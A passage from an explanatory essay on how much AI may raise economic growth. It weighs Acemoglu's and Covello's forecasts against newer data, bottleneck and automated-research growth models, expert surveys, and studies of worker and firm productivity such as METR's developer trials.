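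That was a reasonable doubt in 2024, but progress has been much faster than he expected. On OpenAI's test of professional tasks, AI has moved from just below parity with professionals to well above it. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development, an effect Acemoglu's estimate leaves out. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and coding tools that speed up AI research.

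Even slow progress changes the forecast a lot. If AI cuts labour costs by 27% at first and task times then fall by 8% a year, the saving after ten years is 68%, and Acemoglu's total becomes 1.7%. This counts only faster work on the same tasks. Better AI should also be able to do more tasks and make more of them worth automating, and the formula multiplies these effects together.

### The forecast with newer inputs

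The last column shows what Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes when only one input changes.

| Input | Acemoglu, 2024 | Late 2026 | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy in exposed tasks | 20% | 40%, on Arnon's reading of the same ratings | 1.3% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23%, at constant prices | Unknown, perhaps 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 45%, from Merali's experiment | 1.1% |
| AI's ability | Fixed | Task times fall by 8% a year | 1.7% |
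| Adoption | No delay | 24.6% of businesses, mostly light use | Less than 0.66% |

The first three changes together give a gain of 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.535, or 4.8%. If task times also keep falling by 8% a year, the gain is about 8%. But firms won't use AI for every task where it is profitable by 2034. If they use it for half of those tasks, the gain is about 4%, or 0.4 percentage points a year. That is six times Acemoglu's forecast but still less than the boost from the information technology boom of the late 1990s. These inputs don't support forecasts of explosive growth, which require AI to take over far more of the economy or greatly speed up research.

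Acemoglu could still turn out to be right. If the exposed share and the share worth automating are both twice what he assumed, but by 2034 firms use AI for only a quarter of the tasks where it would be profitable, the errors cancel and the gain is still 0.66%. Because his inputs are out of date, his calculation is no longer a good reason to expect so small a gain, but only the outcome can show whether the number was wrong.

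### Covello's trillion-dollar question

Investors ask whether AI will earn back what companies spend on it. In the 2024 Goldman Sachs report, Covello estimated that spending on data centres, power and applications would exceed $1 trillion within several years, and asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He argued that AI would have to solve very complex problems to justify that cost, and that it wasn't designed to do so. He thought people add most value by noticing exceptions and nuances, and found it hard to imagine a model trained on historical data doing the same.

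He also rejected the comparison with the early internet, which was cheap from the start. Amazon could undercut bookshops because it didn't need shops. He doubted that AI would become cheap, since Nvidia had no serious competitor in AI chips. After eighteen months of generative AI, he said, no one had found a transformative or cost-effective use for it.

In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), Covello acknowledged mistakes in his earlier predictions. Consumers had taken up AI far more than he expected. He had also predicted that the big cloud companies would cut their spending if their shares lagged, but they spent more when that happened. He said that the technology had made "incredible progress", yet he was at least as sceptical about the economics as before, because chip makers were taking the profits while their customers lost money. He thinks the economic case depends on whether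 the businesses that buy AI make or save money with it.

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, so its revenue is a good test of the forecasts. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). By the end of October, its annualised revenue was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). At the end of 2024, forecasters who expected rapid progress had predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined revenue of $16 billion a year later.

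Customers evidently have found uses they will pay for, so Covello's remark of 2024 is out of date. So is INET's claim that no AI firm has a feasible path to profit, at least for Anthropic. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. It still made an operating loss of $693 million, but the loss a year earlier was $2.1 billion. (The net loss of $80.7 billion in the headlines was mostly an accounting charge, because notes that Anthropic had issued to investors rose in value.)

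But Covello's question remains open. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. This total is about eleven years of revenue at the October rate. Anthropic also warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

INET makes a similar argument about the whole economy. Using Arnon's forecast, it calculates that AI will add $2.9 trillion to American output from 2025 to 2035, less than the $4.5 trillion the industry will invest. But the calculation also uses Arnon's 23%, and it stops in 2035, while he expects the yearly gain to be nearly twice as large by 2055.

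Revenue is an even poorer measure of whether customers gain. A firm that pays $1 million for AI is better off only if it saves or earns more than that. Covello thinks many firms buy AI because they fear falling behind, and such firms might keep paying for years without a return. Anthropic's customer base is also narrow, with five customers providing about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On the other hand, revenue doesn't count the benefit to the many people who use free versions.

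Investors' returns are also a poor measure of the economic effect because competition can hold down profits even when AI saves labor. Covello himself argued in 2024 that savings from AI would not raise a company's profits for long, since its competitors could buy the same tools and cut their prices. The work would still take fewer hours, and customers would pay less for it. Productivity could therefore rise a lot even if the trillion dollars never earned a decent return.

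## Could very capable AI still change the economy slowly?

The 2024 forecasts of a minor impact assumed that AI would affect only a small part of the economy. Other economists expect AI to outdo people at most intellectual work fairly soon, yet still expect growth of only a few per cent a year. Their argument is about the work that remains after AI has done everything it can, so using better inputs in Acemoglu's formula doesn't answer it.

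### The slowest step

Suppose a workshop makes kitchens that each take 20 hours to design and 20 hours to build. Its staff can all do both jobs and work a total of 400 hours a week, so they finish ten kitchens. If AI software makes design instant, they can spend all 400 hours building and finish 20. Improving the software further won't raise output, because building is now the bottleneck task, the one that AI doesn't speed up and that limits the output of the whole process. If the staff were instead split evenly between designers who couldn't build and builders, the workshop would still finish only ten kitchens a week.

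The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. If the tasks that take up a share *a* of all working time become free and instant, and the rest take as long as before, output rises to at most 1 / (1 − *a*) times its old level.

| Share of work that becomes free and instant | Output, compared with before | Extra growth a year if the change takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.5% |
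| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% |
| 80% | 5 times | 11.3% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% |
| 99% | 100 times | 35.9% |

Even automating half of all work in 15 years, which would be extraordinarily fast, would not bring double-digit growth. The last tasks to be automated add the most output, so going from 80% to 90% adds more than the first 80% did. Economic forecasts should therefore differ greatly depending on whether they assume AI will do most work or nearly all of it.

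The doubling also assumes that every kitchen needs design and building in the same proportions as before. A workshop with free design might design kitchens that are quicker to assemble. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and one kind of work becomes 1% cheaper, firms use 0.5% more of it relative to other work. For values of σ below 1, the limit becomes (1 / (1 − *a*))^(1 / (1 − σ)). With half of all work free, output doubles if σ is 0 and quadruples if σ is 0.5. It rises nearly sixfold if σ is about 0.6, the default in GATE, the growth model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*.

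In GATE, growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Epoch AI tried much stricter bottlenecks, and the model usually still produced a huge acceleration within five years. Epoch AI considers such a large acceleration implausible, which suggests the model leaves out something important. Nobody can measure σ for an economy in which AI does half the work, because no such economy has existed.

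### Spending moves to what AI can't do

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that when productivity grows unevenly, the sectors where it grows slowest come to dominate the economy. The kitchen workshop shows why. If software makes design ten times faster, each kitchen takes 22 hours instead of 40, and output rises by 82%. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9%, and a third adds less than 1%. The gains shrink because design was half the work at first but only an eleventh of it after the first improvement. Building also comes to account for most of the price of a kitchen. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a similar example, in which writing becomes 100 times faster but the economy only doubles because people also want buildings.

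Something similar has already happened with computing. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an essay in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing by about 2% a year. Jones calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although almost everything else on it worked. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

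Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a growth model on this idea and fitted it to American data. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Most of that gain came after machines had taken over a task, because the machines kept improving. Within a given task, machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. After 20 years, productivity in an automated task is therefore about 80% higher than if people had kept doing it. But productivity grows slowly in the tasks people still do, and this holds back overall growth.

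The weak-links model's forecasts vary enormously with its assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) highlights a result in which output is 4% higher by 2040, about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario that *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) found for the model, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. That reply predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. The model therefore shows how capable AI and slow growth could go together, but not whether they will. That depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, which the modellers have to assume.

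### What double-digit growth would require

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, from September 2026, they nevertheless call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that it would require five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly and in every part of the economy.
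2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on messy jobs, services they want from another person, or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

A forecast that depends on five things all happening is less likely to be correct than it looks. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. They aren't independent, though, since an AI that could automate research could probably automate much else.

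The fifth assumption may not be necessary. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models of a fully automated economy, found that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Today, each extra machine adds less output than the last unless there are also more people to run the machines. But suppose $100 worth of machines could produce $40 of output a year without workers. If half of that output went into new machines and $5 worth wore out, the stock of machines would grow by 15% a year, and output would grow with it.

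This example supports the third assumption. If only a fifth of output goes into new machines, which is closer to what Americans invest now, growth is 3% a year. Moll and Imas say that a slightly extended textbook model can produce explosive growth with innocuous-looking numbers, but they doubt that the real economy meets the model's conditions.

Jones gives a reason to take the fourth assumption seriously. Bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the risks. If production is a chain of weak links, damaging one link can cause large losses, so someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do harm out of proportion to the size of the banking industry.

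Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4% to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. They recommend first thinking about how rich a country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Being twice as rich by 2041 requires growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make the country ten times as rich by then and 100 times as rich after 30 years. This is a good habit because it is easy to miss that 15% annual growth quadruples a family's income in a decade. Even their baseline would be a large change, since the United States has not had a decade of growth above 3.5% a year since 1992–2001.

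Moll has bet money on his view, though Imas is not a party to the bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within about a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak means a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. The bet is a clean test of explosive growth but a poor test of the baseline, because Moll would win whether growth stayed at 2% or was 12% every year.

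### Someone has to check it

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, thinks AI creates its own bottleneck, which he calls the "verification tax". AI produces finished-looking work that may be wrong in plausible ways, so anyone accountable for the result has to check it. By contrast, a spreadsheet can pass on a wrong number but doesn't invent arithmetic, and a search engine doesn't make up sources. Frey gives the example of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency court motion containing fabricated citations. The firm's own reviewers missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them.

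Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to draft a contract and one hour to check it. AI drafts it instantly, but the lawyer now needs two hours to check a text she didn't write. The job takes two hours instead of four, so she is only twice as productive. If checking takes four hours, she saves no time. Frey also worries that firms that stop hiring juniors will run out of people who know enough to check.

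Few companies use AI more than Anthropic, and its staff have run into this limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, the AI agents its employees worked with put in six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week, so staff were building tools to monitor the agents instead. Although the verification tax reduced the gain from AI, the company still produced more code per person and processed more contracts.

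Frey's argument is strongest where mistakes are serious and hard to see, as in law and medicine. It is much weaker where a computer can do the checking, as with a proof in Lean, and it gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. A partner in a law firm doesn't redo every calculation by a trusted accountant, and the time that firms spend checking AI should fall if it proves as reliable. It is hard to say how fast. AI could do some of the checking, but the Center for AI Safety's automatic judge approved more than twice as much freelance work as human evaluators did.

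### Robots cost too much

Much of the work that language models can't do is physical. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to automation by robots, while nursing and general repairs are not. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices follow their past trend, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

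The two percentages have different bases, so subtracting one from the other isn't valid. According to 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the study, physical tasks take up 46% of American working time and robots can do 74% of them, or 34% of all working hours. Welding shows why so little of this is profitable. A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result, and automating all of that costs about five times as much as paying a person.

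The 46% also gives a rough idea of how much physical work could limit output. If the economy had the fixed proportions of the kitchen workshop, and AI made all other work free while robots did nothing, output could more than double, but it could rise no further than 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2 times its present level.

The forecast of 40 years assumes that robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, a total fall of 70%. At 10% a year, the same fall would take less than 12 years, and at 20% it would take between five and six. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) expects robots to become much cheaper, eventually costing less than $1 an hour to run. A humanoid robot uses about three cents of electricity an hour. Running its AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but that would fall to about a cent after six years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

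Both could be right, because Anthropic is measuring today's robots and 80,000 Hours is imagining mass-produced ones. *The AI industrial explosion* adds that an AI able to do any remote job could probably operate robots too, which would remove the need to program each robot for each task. Such an AI would not by itself make motors, hands and batteries cheap. The 0.3% figure is good evidence that robots won't transform the economy in the next few years, but the 40-year estimate is only an extrapolation, and a breakthrough in manufacturing would invalidate it.

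### How slowly things spread

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to spread slowly because it has to go through a series of stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in the method doesn't shorten the later stages.

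The limits are tightest where errors can kill. One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but much worse in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found. Hospitals have good reason to try such tools slowly, and they would still need to test a tool built on a more powerful model.

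This argument explains slow change in medicine better than in advertising or software, where a company can try AI and drop it within a week. It also fits the US census figures, which show that many businesses use AI, but mostly lightly. But like the J-curve, the argument could explain almost any slow decade, and its defenders haven't said how fast AI would have to spread to count as evidence against it.

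### Research that outruns the bottlenecks

All these arguments depend on the bottlenecks staying fixed. The main reply is that AI could do the research that removes them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that robotics might take longer and that regulation might slow AI in medicine and law. But he expects automated engineers to end up "solving all the remaining bottlenecks" (quoted in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*).

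If AI does the research that improves AI software, progress could speed up or slow down, depending on which of two effects is stronger. Each doubling of software quality is harder than the last, because researchers have used up the easier ideas, but better software also gets more research done. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, but the improved AI does twice as much research each month, the second doubling takes nine months, the third takes 6.75 months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months. Economists call this a singularity, the point at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the successive doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

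*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors. Better software, for example, could help engineers design chips, which then run more software. A second loop is economic, because a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research. In a simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

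No real economy can become infinite, so the result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks wouldn't stop it early, provided that AI automates tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model implies something similar, since their forecasts also explode when automation is fast. The two groups disagree more about how fast AI will take over tasks than about how an explosion would work.

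Anton Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors, also led Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, in which AI-driven research adds at most 0.6% to the stock of useful ideas. The two results are compatible because the scenarios end in 2030, while the simulation's six years start only once software research is fully automated. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't reached that point, even if AI does a growing share of their research.

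Competition between inventors could also slow AI's effect on the economy. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose between small improvements and risky, radical ones. AI makes radical ideas easier to find, but it also helps rivals replace them sooner, so each idea earns money for less time. Firms in the model switch to safer, incremental work once automation passes a certain level. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also cites a finding that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics has narrowed by 4.6%. More productive scientists may be more likely to use AI, so the first figure doesn't show how much AI changes a given scientist's output. Still, the number of papers or patents could rise quickly without a matching rise in useful knowledge.

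Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the broadest case for explosive growth. AI workers can be copied, so the workforce could grow as fast as investors can pay for chips. Rapid automation would also produce a large one-off gain over a short period. They considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and judged that none decisively rules out growth ten times as fast as today's. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of such growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI becomes able to replace human labour broadly. That is a serious possibility, but their argument shows only that the objections are inconclusive, and economists can expect moderate growth without having a conclusive objection to faster growth.

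The historical evidence partly supports both sides. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that growth accelerated with farming and again with the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up. Those countries could copy technology from elsewhere, which the richest countries can't do. But they still had to build roads, factories and housing, so the need for construction evidently isn't enough by itself to keep growth below 10%.

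### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

AI can help firms reorganise, which electric motors couldn't do for factory owners. An agent can connect a company's databases, translate its old software into a modern language, write new procedures and explain them to each employee. A small firm that can't afford consultants could use AI to plan its reorganisation. If an established company still refuses to change, a new one built around AI can take its customers.

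This argument is persuasive for office work, and businesses have taken up AI faster than they did earlier technologies. The best test would be whether firms that let AI manage the changeover finish it sooner than firms that don't, but good evidence on that is lacking. Anthropic's staff adopted agents very quickly and then couldn't keep up with them, which suggests that faster adoption is possible but runs into other limits.

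AI also can't speed everything up. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. Planning permission, union agreements and court rulings depend on people who may not want to move faster. AI could prepare the paperwork for all of these in minutes, but the waiting would remain and make up nearly all of the delay. People could change such rules if the benefits of AI became obvious, so these limits are as much political as technical.

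### What economists and AI staff expect

If AI developers expect explosive growth and economists don't, either group might be wrong about AI or about economics. Karger and colleagues' survey provides the best evidence on which explanation is right. Besides the 69 economists, it covered 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, gave probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030, and then forecast the economy again under each scenario.

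| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Does almost all such jobs that take five days; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Outdoes all freelance programmers and paralegals; robots can help in any home or factory | 14% |

The scenarios described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, but respondents had to judge for themselves how widely firms would use it.

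The groups gave similar odds to the moderate and rapid AI scenarios combined: economists 61%, AI experts 62%, the accurate forecasters 55% and the public 59%. Karger and colleagues report that the median growth forecast was 2.5% a year in every group, including among employees of AI companies. That is above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%, but far below explosive growth. So the AI insiders who publish forecasts of 10% or 30% don't represent the views of everyone in their industry.

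Under the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year around 2050, and the experts as a whole forecast about 4%. Growth of 3.5% would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Even with this moderate growth, economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55%, and they attributed about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

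The disagreement is mostly about economics. If the median economist became certain of rapid AI progress, they would raise their 2050 growth forecast by only about one percentage point, from 2.5% to 3.5%. But economists' 80% confidence range, still assuming rapid progress, ran from 1% to 7%. Even if they knew what AI could do, they would still be very unsure about growth. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts differ more over AI's effects than over its progress. Differences within each group were also larger than differences between groups.

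Moll and Imas agree with AI developers about the technology and still expect growth of only 4% to 5%, which is higher than the economists' median for the rapid scenario. The economists' forecast may be too low, because it assumes robots that could work in any home or factory at human cost, which would remove the bottleneck that Anthropic's robot study found. Some of the economists argued that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, but that record comes from economies without such robots.

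A survey by Anthropic seems to point the other way. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the groups share a view of how AI's capabilities would affect employment, even though they disagree about how capable it will become.

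However, the comparison is with the general public and concerns unemployment, not growth, so it doesn't show how Anthropic's staff differ from economists. It does support one of Moll and Imas's explanations for very high growth forecasts, that people in AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of other Americans. Programmers at an AI company may be seeing the future of all office work, or their jobs may be unusually well suited to AI.

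Discussion doesn't seem to bring forecasters closer to agreement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 5%. The organisers paid participants to explain their forecasts and to understand the other side's. By the end, the experts' median was still 25% and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%, according to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views of AI each spent 20 to 80 hours on one another's arguments, and their forecasts didn't converge either. The article attributes this to weak arguments, which leave people with the beliefs they started from. The growth models are one example, because a small change in their assumptions about automation can turn ordinary growth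 into a singularity.

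## What have studies of workers, firms and jobs found?

Many workers finish particular tasks faster with AI, but most firms report no effect on their productivity or staff numbers. Young people in jobs that AI can partly do may already be finding less work, though researchers disagree about the cause. Studies take a year or more to run and publish, so most of these results describe older AI systems, from 2024 or earlier.

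### Experiments on single tasks

Acemoglu based part of his forecast on a study of customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a company introducing an assistant built on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour.

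New agents benefited most. Imas puts the gain for less experienced agents at 30% to 35% in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of this research. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. One likely reason is that the assistant had picked up good agents' habits from past conversations, so they had nothing to learn from it.

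Other early trials had more mixed results. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 were 25% faster and produced better work, but on tasks beyond its ability they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it. In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners a GPT-4 adviser for five months. The average effect on revenue and profit was too small to distinguish from chance. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while weak ones did 8% to 10% worse, perhaps because their owners were less able to tell good advice from bad.

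The gains tend to shrink as the setting gets closer to ordinary work. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower still in studies of rollouts that researchers had not arranged. More than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, which supports Acemoglu's complaint about the evidence.

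### METR's trials with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI on harder work in a METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

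Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The researchers warned that many of the likely causes of the slowdown were specific to this setting, in which experts worked on code they knew very well and had to meet high standards. The developers' mistaken belief matters more widely, because many studies of AI rely on people's own estimates of the time they save.

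METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were switching to AI agents such as Claude Code. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results in February. In this table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Developers | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
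| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so chance could explain the apparent gains. But METR thinks the second trial probably underestimated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI.

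If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't affect the rest, it saves 25% of the total time, assuming the tasks are equally long. But a trial will find no saving if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't help with. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much. The slowdown of 19% is therefore out of date, and no one has replaced it with a reliable figure.

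Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

Even the smaller figures are probably too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see public results for two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

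### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI, and the executives themselves used it for about an hour and a half a week. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), more than 90% of the executives reported no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89% reported none on labour productivity. The often-quoted figure of "over 80%" comes from an earlier summary by Yotzov and colleagues. The average productivity gain was 0.29%.

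Those three years began around when ChatGPT appeared, so for much of the period many firms had barely started using AI. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. They thought about two-thirds of the cut would come from hiring fewer people. American employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Finance chiefs in the United States reported larger effects. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 of them that same winter. They asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and staff numbers. Those answers implied an average gain of 0.6%, which is the gain for a firm that credited AI with 0.5% more revenue and 0.1%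 fewer staff.

Baslandze and colleagues think the implied gain is smaller than the reported one because the benefits take time to produce revenue. The executives' forecasts for 2026 imply a gain of 1.8%, the same as the gain they reported for 2025. But the executives may have overestimated what AI did for them, as the developers in METR's study did. The implied gain could also be too low, because savings that firms have to pass on to customers, as Covello expected, don't raise revenue.

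In both surveys, the estimated effect of AI on jobs was close to zero up to the end of 2025. For 2026, the finance chiefs expected AI to reduce American employment by about 0.4%, or roughly 500,000 jobs, with large firms cutting staff and small ones adding some. Neither survey can establish what AI caused, because executives have to guess how their firms would have done without it.

### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

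*The GenAI Divide*, published by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab in July 2025, gave a much bleaker figure. It reported that only 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value" and that most had made no measurable difference to profit and loss (quoted in Virtualization Review, *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'*, 2025). Press reports worded the finding differently. Virtualization Review itself wrote that 95% of organisations were getting no return, while Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune that about 5% of pilots achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". Most managers would consider a pilot that saves a firm $200,000 a year a success, but it would not extract millions or accelerate revenue.

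The 5% figure also leaves out the most common way of using AI, through general tools such as ChatGPT. Penn (2025) points out in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure Are Completely Wrong About Enterprise AI* that the figure refers to tools that a firm bought or built for a particular task. About 40% of firms had successfully deployed general tools. *The GenAI Divide* warns that its six months of observation may have been too short for complex systems.

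The podcast host Robert Wiblin found a more basic problem: 80% of the firms surveyed had never piloted a custom tool. If 20 firms in 100 ran a pilot and five succeeded, the success rate among those that tried was 25%, and most of the supposed failures had never tried. Wiblin adds that all the report's authors were developing or selling the kind of agent software they recommended.

Even the 25% figure is unreliable, because it comes from the same weak data. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025) cites Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who noticed that the 95% figure appears in a single sentence with no explanation of the calculation. *The GenAI Divide* drew on 52 interviews and what it calls "hundreds of data points". Many custom AI projects surely do stall, but we can't work out how many from this report.

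### How a gain on a task disappears

Firms notice so little mainly because people use AI for a small part of their work. American employees in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used it for about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI makes someone 30% more productive during those hours, the top of the range in field experiments, her total output rises by about 1.4%. A manager could easily miss a change of that size among the normal fluctuations of a business.

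Some of the extra output is also worth little. METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Building it in one hour instead of ten would make them ten times as fast, but their employer gains very little if they would never have built it by hand. This would explain why people in METR's survey reported a much larger gain in speed than in value.

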